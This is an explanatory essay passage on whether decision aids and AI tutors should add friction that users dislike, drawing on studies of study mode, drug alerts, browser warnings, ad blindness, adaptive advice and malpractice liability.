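The most useful figure would be how often students leave study mode on when they have homework due, but OpenAI's published totals are much broader. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that classwork and homework messages in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week, which includes both students who want hints and those who want answers. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to build study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best "through iteration and student feedback". If that feedback consists mainly of ratings, it could favour hints that give away more of the answer.

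*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from four university courses, most of them with AI tutors designed to guide students with questions and hints. When the AI offered guidance, students ignored it 49% of the time and asked directly for the answer another 18%. These figures are approximate, because they come from an AI classifier that agreed moderately well with human raters. When tools were optional, students used them mostly around exams, and in one case 59% of a semester's use fell in a single week.

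In a separate set of tutoring conversations in which students had rated each response, Kobler and colleagues found no correlation between satisfaction and how well the exchange fitted the teaching goals. A negative correlation would be more alarming, because a company that selected on satisfaction would then tend to remove good teaching. With no correlation, selecting on satisfaction would not systematically remove good teaching, but it wouldn't protect it either.

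Counting messages could be just as misleading. One biochemistry tutor gave answers when students pressed for them, and its conversations averaged 9.0 messages. A stricter tutor in the same course kept asking questions until students showed that they understood, and its conversations averaged 14.5. A company that wanted more engagement would prefer the stricter tutor, so pursuing engagement doesn't always mean removing friction. But long conversations can also mean that students are stuck. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), programming students sent 11.1 messages per problem to a chatbot that asked guiding questions but couldn't see the problem. They sent between 4.1 and 5.1 to three other versions, which gave direct help, could see the problem, or both.

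Students can also leave a strict tutor for another chatbot. In the same study, seven of the 30 students (23%) whose chatbot asked guiding questions and had access to the problem said they also used an outside AI, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the groups, the most common reason students gave for using an outside AI was that the help had been inadequate. If more students leave a strict tutor, its own records will make it look better than it is, because the remaining users will be the ones who like being asked questions.

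*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) attributes such behaviour partly to students' circumstances. A student may welcome a hint when trying to understand a topic but ignore the same hint an hour before a deadline. Ratings and usage therefore depend on when students use a tool as well as on its design.

### Warnings that people stop heeding

Hospitals and browser makers have interrupted people with warnings for much longer than AI companies have. Many hospital systems show an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that could harm the patient. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because alerts often concern risks the doctor already knows about or risks that don't apply to the patient. But doctors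 who get used to dismissing pointless alerts may also dismiss an important one.

This problem, called alert fatigue, could come from the number of alerts or from clinicians growing used to them over time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found more support for the first explanation. Among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. But their response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over the following months.

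People seem to habituate to security warnings, meaning that they grow used to them and stop responding. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what the apps could access. People heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

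People heed many security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked past fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. The two browsers have different users, but the gap in responses to certificate warnings suggests that a warning's design greatly affects whether people heed it.

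The experiments on cognitive forcing mostly lasted a single session, but a loan officer might see the same screen forty times a day for years. By the second month, the officer may be entering a first answer without reading the file, so the benefit found in those experiments could shrink or disappear. It could also last, as the response to new alerts did in Ancker and colleagues' study. Finding out which is more likely for AI advice will require longer trials.

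A warning that is almost impossible to dismiss can be dangerous. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomly assigned clinicians to an alert that blocked a risky combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic, or to the usual procedure. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. They removed a safeguard that worked as designed because it was harming patients, not because users rated it poorly.

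### Firms that measured longer-term effects

Companies sometimes reject the option that looks best in a short test. Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, and showing more ads usually raises revenue at first. But people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes their approach to measuring it.

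In their method, two groups of people see different ads for several weeks, then both see the same ads. If one group still clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned earlier. The researchers used such results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that Google wouldn't have to wait months before every decision. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind that article, reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined how blind to ads they became. These studies led Google to halve the number of ads it showed in mobile searches.

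Google removed something that users disliked because it expected to earn more in the long run, so companies do not always follow only immediate metrics. But a company that makes people think before they see AI advice may lose users and gain nothing from their better decisions. A bank has a stronger incentive to keep such a step in its own software, because it pays for its officers' mistakes.

Facebook also keeps a "holdout group" of users who see none of the changes it is testing, so that it can measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period (Collis, *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*). The loan software company could do the same by leaving some officers on the original screen for the whole year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point loss of accuracy from more confident wording, it would need about 27,000 decisions with each version. Detecting the combined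 fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 with each version. The company would still have to measure accuracy, because the year's changes would look like a success if it compared only satisfaction.

Asking people what they want can sometimes correct a metric based on what they do. Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured posts that users were likely to click on, like or reply to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared the posts it chose with the most recent posts from accounts that users followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. Yet users said they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

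In the GPT-4o tests, the worse version had scored higher on both engagement and user ratings. Here, users' ratings showed a problem that engagement data did not, perhaps because people could tell from reading an angry post that they didn't want more like it.

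## What to do when preferred and effective designs differ

Suppose a bank tests two screens and finds that its loan officers decide more accurately with the one they like less. Judgment-first experiments with AI advice haven't produced that result, but the active physics classes and the Connect Four pop-up did, so a bank could get it too. The case for choosing the more accurate screen goes like this:

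1. A decision aid exists to improve decisions.
2. Officers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong.
3. Their ratings therefore leave out what matters most about the aid.
4. So the bank should choose by accuracy.

Accuracy is rarely the only purpose of a decision aid. Banks also buy them to process files faster, and a step that uses up the saved time for a tiny gain in accuracy may defeat that purpose. Someone using a chatbot to choose a restaurant may reasonably accept a slightly worse restaurant to avoid ten minutes of thinking.

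The claim about missing feedback has better support. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to learn how an investment turned out. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* describes asking hospital staff how well their prescribing alerts worked. Of the 17 who answered, eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none had any evidence for their opinion. But a bank can do something about missing feedback, so it isn't a permanent reason to ignore officers' opinions.

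Officers who can't judge their own accuracy can still tell how much work a screen creates for them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 34% agreed that the time they lost to the AI's false alarms outweighed its benefits. They may have misjudged the benefits, but they did lose time to the false alarms.

Users may also give up on a tool they find too demanding. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's advice because they found weighing it too burdensome. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects consumers to abandon demanding systems but thinks professionals in medicine or law may put up with more. That is plausible, but the radiologists in the field study were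 professionals and still stopped using the advice.

The first three steps justify choosing the more accurate design only if the errors it prevents outweigh the extra effort and people keep using the tool.

### Who pays for the effort and who pays for the errors

Satisfaction questionnaires go to the people who use a decision aid, not to the applicants or patients affected by their decisions. A loan officer who spends two more minutes on each of 100 files loses more than three hours, but the bank benefits if fewer loans go bad, and applicants benefit if fewer of them are wrongly refused. Similarly, an alert may annoy a doctor, but the patient suffers if the doctor prescribes the wrong drug.

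The best reason to overrule users' preferences is that users do the work while someone else benefits. This reason holds even if users aren't mistaken about anything. An officer could know exactly how many errors a screen prevents and still dislike the unpaid work of using it.

But friction can also put the people it is meant to protect at risk. Strom and colleagues' drug alert delayed treatment for four patients, although Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm.

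### When behaviour conflicts with considered preferences

A bank might watch what officers do instead of using questionnaires, but their behavior may not show what they want, even if most of them skip the first answer whenever the screen lets them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why by comparing online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

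In their model, a person looks at a series of items, such as videos. The person has a considered preference about how long to continue, and an impulse that sometimes makes them look at the next item regardless. Let *v* be the value of an item the person really wants, where 1 is the value of spending the same time on something else. Let *q* be the chance, after each item, that the person still really wants to continue, and *p* the chance that an item triggers the impulse. On average:

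items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − 1) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted. The second covers the items they looked at only because of the impulse, each of which wastes time worth 1. The person can foresee all this, and stays away altogether if the net value would be negative. Here is an invented example with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8:

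| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Items viewed | Net value to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, people watch more and benefit less, until they suddenly quit. The platform can't detect the problem from viewing figures before they quit. If it had made the videos interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.83 with no impulse, people would also have watched six videos, but with a net value of 3 instead of 1.5. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't come from greed.

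The model concerns media platforms, but the same problem arises when loan officers skip the first answer. An officer may do so on impulse at the end of a long day and regret it, or may have decided after careful thought that the step wastes time. The bank's records would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the bank would need other evidence, such as which setting officers choose for the following week when they have no file in front of them.

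The model also relies on the assumption that a person's considered preference is their real one. Many people would agree, but it doesn't follow that everyone would choose friction after enough thought. An experienced officer may still prefer to see the advice at once after reflecting on it.

### Autonomy and consent

Some people would object to imposing a disliked design on adults even if it were certain to improve their decisions. Imposing it overrides users' own judgment of how much effort a decision deserves, which is hard to justify when they are deciding about their own lives and will bear the consequences.

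The objection has less force for the loan officer, who is deciding about other people's money and accepted the bank's procedures on taking the job. But someone who would lose their job by refusing hasn't agreed very freely, and accepting the bank's procedures doesn't cover steps that the bank disguises. The "wait" design in the 2021 experiment, for example, presented thinking time as processing time. A bank that wants officers to consent to such a delay has to tell them what it is for.

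A better reply is to let users commit themselves in advance. On Monday morning, an officer could set the screen to require a first answer all week, knowing that by Friday afternoon they will want to skip it. Even when the step annoys them, the officer is following their own plan. The commitment has to be harder to undo than ChatGPT's study mode, which students can switch off mid-conversation, but it shouldn't be impossible to undo, since the officer may have an urgent file on Friday. The bank could let officers change the setting at any time but have the change take effect the next day.

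Designers can also choose friction that leaves people free to get the advice. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, prefer an extra click to blocking an AI's answers, partly because blocking could restrict users' freedom. An extra click does little to override users' judgment, but requiring a written justification for every file overrides it much more, even though the advice is still available at the end.

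### When a disliked design is worth imposing

Whether to impose a design depends on how many errors it prevents, what they cost, how much time it takes and whether people keep using it. The value of a design per 100 files, compared with having no AI, is roughly:

share of files on which officers use it × (extra correct decisions × cost of an error − extra minutes × value of a minute)

Suppose officers working alone get 70 of 100 files right. If they see the advice at once, they get 80 right. If they must answer every file themselves before seeing the advice, they get 84 right but need 200 more minutes. If they must answer first on only the 20 riskiest files, they get 83 right and need 40 more minutes. A minute of an officer's time is worth $1. The table shows the value of each design in dollars per 100 files. When officers are allowed to stop using a design and do so, they work without AI.

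| Design | Share of files on which officers use it | An error costs $10 | An error costs $100 | An error costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice at once, optional | 95% | 95 | 950 | 9,500 |
| First answer on every file, optional | 60% | −36 | 720 | 8,280 |
| First answer on 20 files, optional | 90% | 81 | 1,134 | 11,664 |
| First answer on every file, compulsory | 100% | −60 | 1,200 | 13,800 |
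| First answer on 20 files, compulsory | 100% | 90 | 1,260 | 12,960 |

When errors are cheap, the bank should just show the advice. When they cost $1,000, the officers' time hardly matters, and the most accurate design is best if the bank can make officers use it. The stricter of the two compulsory designs is worth its extra 160 minutes only if an error costs more than $160.

If officers are free to stop using the aid, the stricter design does worse than the milder one at every level of stakes in the table. When each error costs $1,000, officers would have to use the stricter design on about 85% of files for it to do as well as the milder one. A software company whose customers can leave will therefore often do more good with a weaker safeguard.

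Making a design compulsory doesn't make people think. Suppose officers enter a careless first answer on some files and do no better on those than if they had seen the advice immediately. If each error costs $1,000, the stricter design beats the milder one only when officers answer seriously on at least 78% of files. That is a lot to expect of someone who sees the same screen forty times a day, because people get used to warnings.

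This assumes that answering first raises accuracy from 80 to 84, which is more than most experiments with AI advice have found. If it doesn't raise accuracy, the compulsory version costs the bank $200 per 100 files and gains it nothing. The formula also leaves out any skill officers build by answering first.

### Friction only on risky or uncertain files

A milder design can even be more accurate. In the break-even example, the AI was right on 80 of 100 files. Having officers answer first raised their accuracy by 20 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points where it was right, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Now suppose the AI can flag the 20 files where its confidence is lowest, and these include half of its 20 errors. Having officers answer first on only those files gains 2 correct decisions where the AI is wrong and loses 0.5 where it is right, a net gain of 1.5 per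 100 files.

This works only if the AI's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version in which the user always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones, and it explicitly assumes that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. Officers may also take a missing flag as a guarantee that the prediction is correct. In the example, the other ten errors are in unflagged files. If the share of those that officers caught fell by 15 percentage points because they had stopped looking, the whole gain would disappear.

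Doctors seem to tolerate interruptions better when they are rare. TechTarget quotes a review of "hard stops", alerts that block a doctor's order until the doctor responds. The alerts were well accepted in two of the studies reviewed, and researchers in one of them attributed this to how rarely the alerts appeared. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial with blood thinners, alerts appeared only when a prescription departed from the label's instructions. Only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. The researchers take this as a sign that the alerts were acceptable, but prescribers may have stayed despite disliking them.

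Collins and colleagues tested friction that depended on the user's skill. They had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, and people could press a button to see an AI's answer. In one group, people who had beaten the AI on a subject in a short quiz had to click a second time to see its answer. Before the second click, they saw a message asking if they really wanted to see the answer and showing how many questions out of ten they and the AI could each expect to get right.

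People in this group asked for the AI's answer less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. But they also asked less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough in the quiz to face a second click. The friction therefore discouraged people from using the AI in the one subject where none of them had outperformed it. The quiz also had only five questions per subject. Someone who knows half the answers will get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time, so the quiz probably overestimated some people's ability.

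### Support that adapts to the user

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let software choose how much help to give people who were picking the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional client. For each question, the software could show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button for requesting advice, or nothing. It had learned from 142 earlier participants which kind of help led to the most correct answers, given factors such as the topic, the person's need for cognition and how well they had done so far.

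In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who got adapted help made more accurate decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI. Neither experiment found that people enjoyed the task less with the adapted help. So a design can improve accuracy without making the task less pleasant. In this case, that may be because the design mostly removed bad advice instead of adding work.

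The software also used information about whether the AI's recommendation was right, and it often withheld recommendations that were wrong. No real system has that information, and one that did could choose correctly between the two programmes without a person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic. They also found it harder to improve people's learning than their decisions. Help chosen to promote learning beat help chosen for accuracy in only the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition.

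In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) ran a fairer test, in which software had to predict when its advice would help. They had 1,096 people estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. After making their own estimates, one group always saw an algorithm's estimate, while another saw it only when the software predicted that it would be better than the person's own. Its predictions were correct 74% of the time, and it showed the advice for 37% of defendants.

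| | Never advised | Always advised | Advised at random times | Advised when likely to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| Advice followed exactly | – | 31% | 68% | 74% |

The gain in accuracy over constant advice is small but statistically significant. The increase in how often people followed the advice is much larger, and most of it also appeared when the advice came at random times. People apparently pay more attention to advice when they get less of it. This could help counter people's tendency to stick to their first answers, one of the main weaknesses of judgment-first designs.

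However, selective advice changed which mistakes people made. About a third of the defendants broke their release terms. Based on the published error rates, people made about 26 false alarms and missed about 14 risks per 100 defendants with constant advice, compared with about 15 false alarms and 17 missed risks with selective advice. On these figures, selective advice is better unless a missed risk is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which a judge worried about violent crime might well believe.

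Withholding advice doesn't suit everyone. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about money accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice, and 38% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had withheld advice (68% compared with 73%), but that difference could be due to chance.

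The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of silence. In the two cases where one group got no advice, the other group was advised to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Self-rated experts may have lost patience with an adviser that kept correcting answers that were already fine. That would still be a reason for an AI to give no advice when it has nothing useful to add.

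### Showing people their own accuracy

If officers rate a screen badly because they can't see the errors it prevents, the bank could show them those errors. It could mix old loans with known outcomes into the daily files, then tell officers each month how many they got right with each screen. In the painting experiments, trying each method separately and getting an explanation persuaded most people that the less comfortable one worked better. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes how professionals rate a decision aid.

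Feedback has to come from real outcomes, because the AI's advice is a poor substitute. Noti and Chen's participants never learned what the defendants had done, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback. Participants who always saw these estimates learned to imitate them. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and these participants almost stopped giving zero too. People without advice chose zero for 10.5% of defendants and were more accurate than usual when they did, so constant advice had taught the other group to avoid a judgment that people made well.

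### Letting people choose

An opt-in mode respects users' wishes but tends to reach the wrong people. When Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's advice behind a button, people high in need for cognition opened it 52% of the time and people low in the trait only 21%, so the second group mostly went without advice. If friction is optional, the people who copy the AI most could be the least likely to switch it on. A bank could instead turn the first-answer step on by default and let officers turn it off, which would also show how many dislike it enough to do so.

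### Professional rules and liability

Rules can help when the person who does the extra work gets none of the benefit. After North Carolina limited how many opioids doctors could prescribe, hospitals added reminders to their prescribing software, some of which blocked the order until the doctor responded, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. The law applied to every hospital, so none had to worry about losing doctors to a competitor with fewer reminders.

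A law requiring judgment-first screens would be premature on the present evidence, because it could make everyone use a design that doesn't work. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reviewed 28 studies of alerts meant to stop doctors ordering unnecessary tests and treatments, and only 12 had favourable results.

Hospitals may adopt these screens anyway for fear of being sued. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient was given a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. Among jurors told that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% among jurors told that the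 radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it.

The second figure is about the same as when the radiologist had no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), so reading the scan twice seems to cancel the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients. If he is right, current law encourages overreliance, and a judgment-first procedure could give radiologists some freedom to use their own judgment.

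The jurors weren't judging whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate, though. The radiologist in the story made the same mistake both times, and ignored a correct warning despite having more opportunity to reconsider. Doctors in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments were less accurate when they answered first, so a hospital that adopted two readings could reduce its legal risk while making more mistakes. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, says that two readings will take longer and that their effect on accuracy needs more research.

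Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might protect radiologists without a second reading. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. The jurors were online volunteers who read a short account of one kind of mistake, whereas a real jury would hear from expert witnesses and deliberate for hours. Nobody has tested what jurors would think of a radiologist who read the scan twice and made an error by following the AI.
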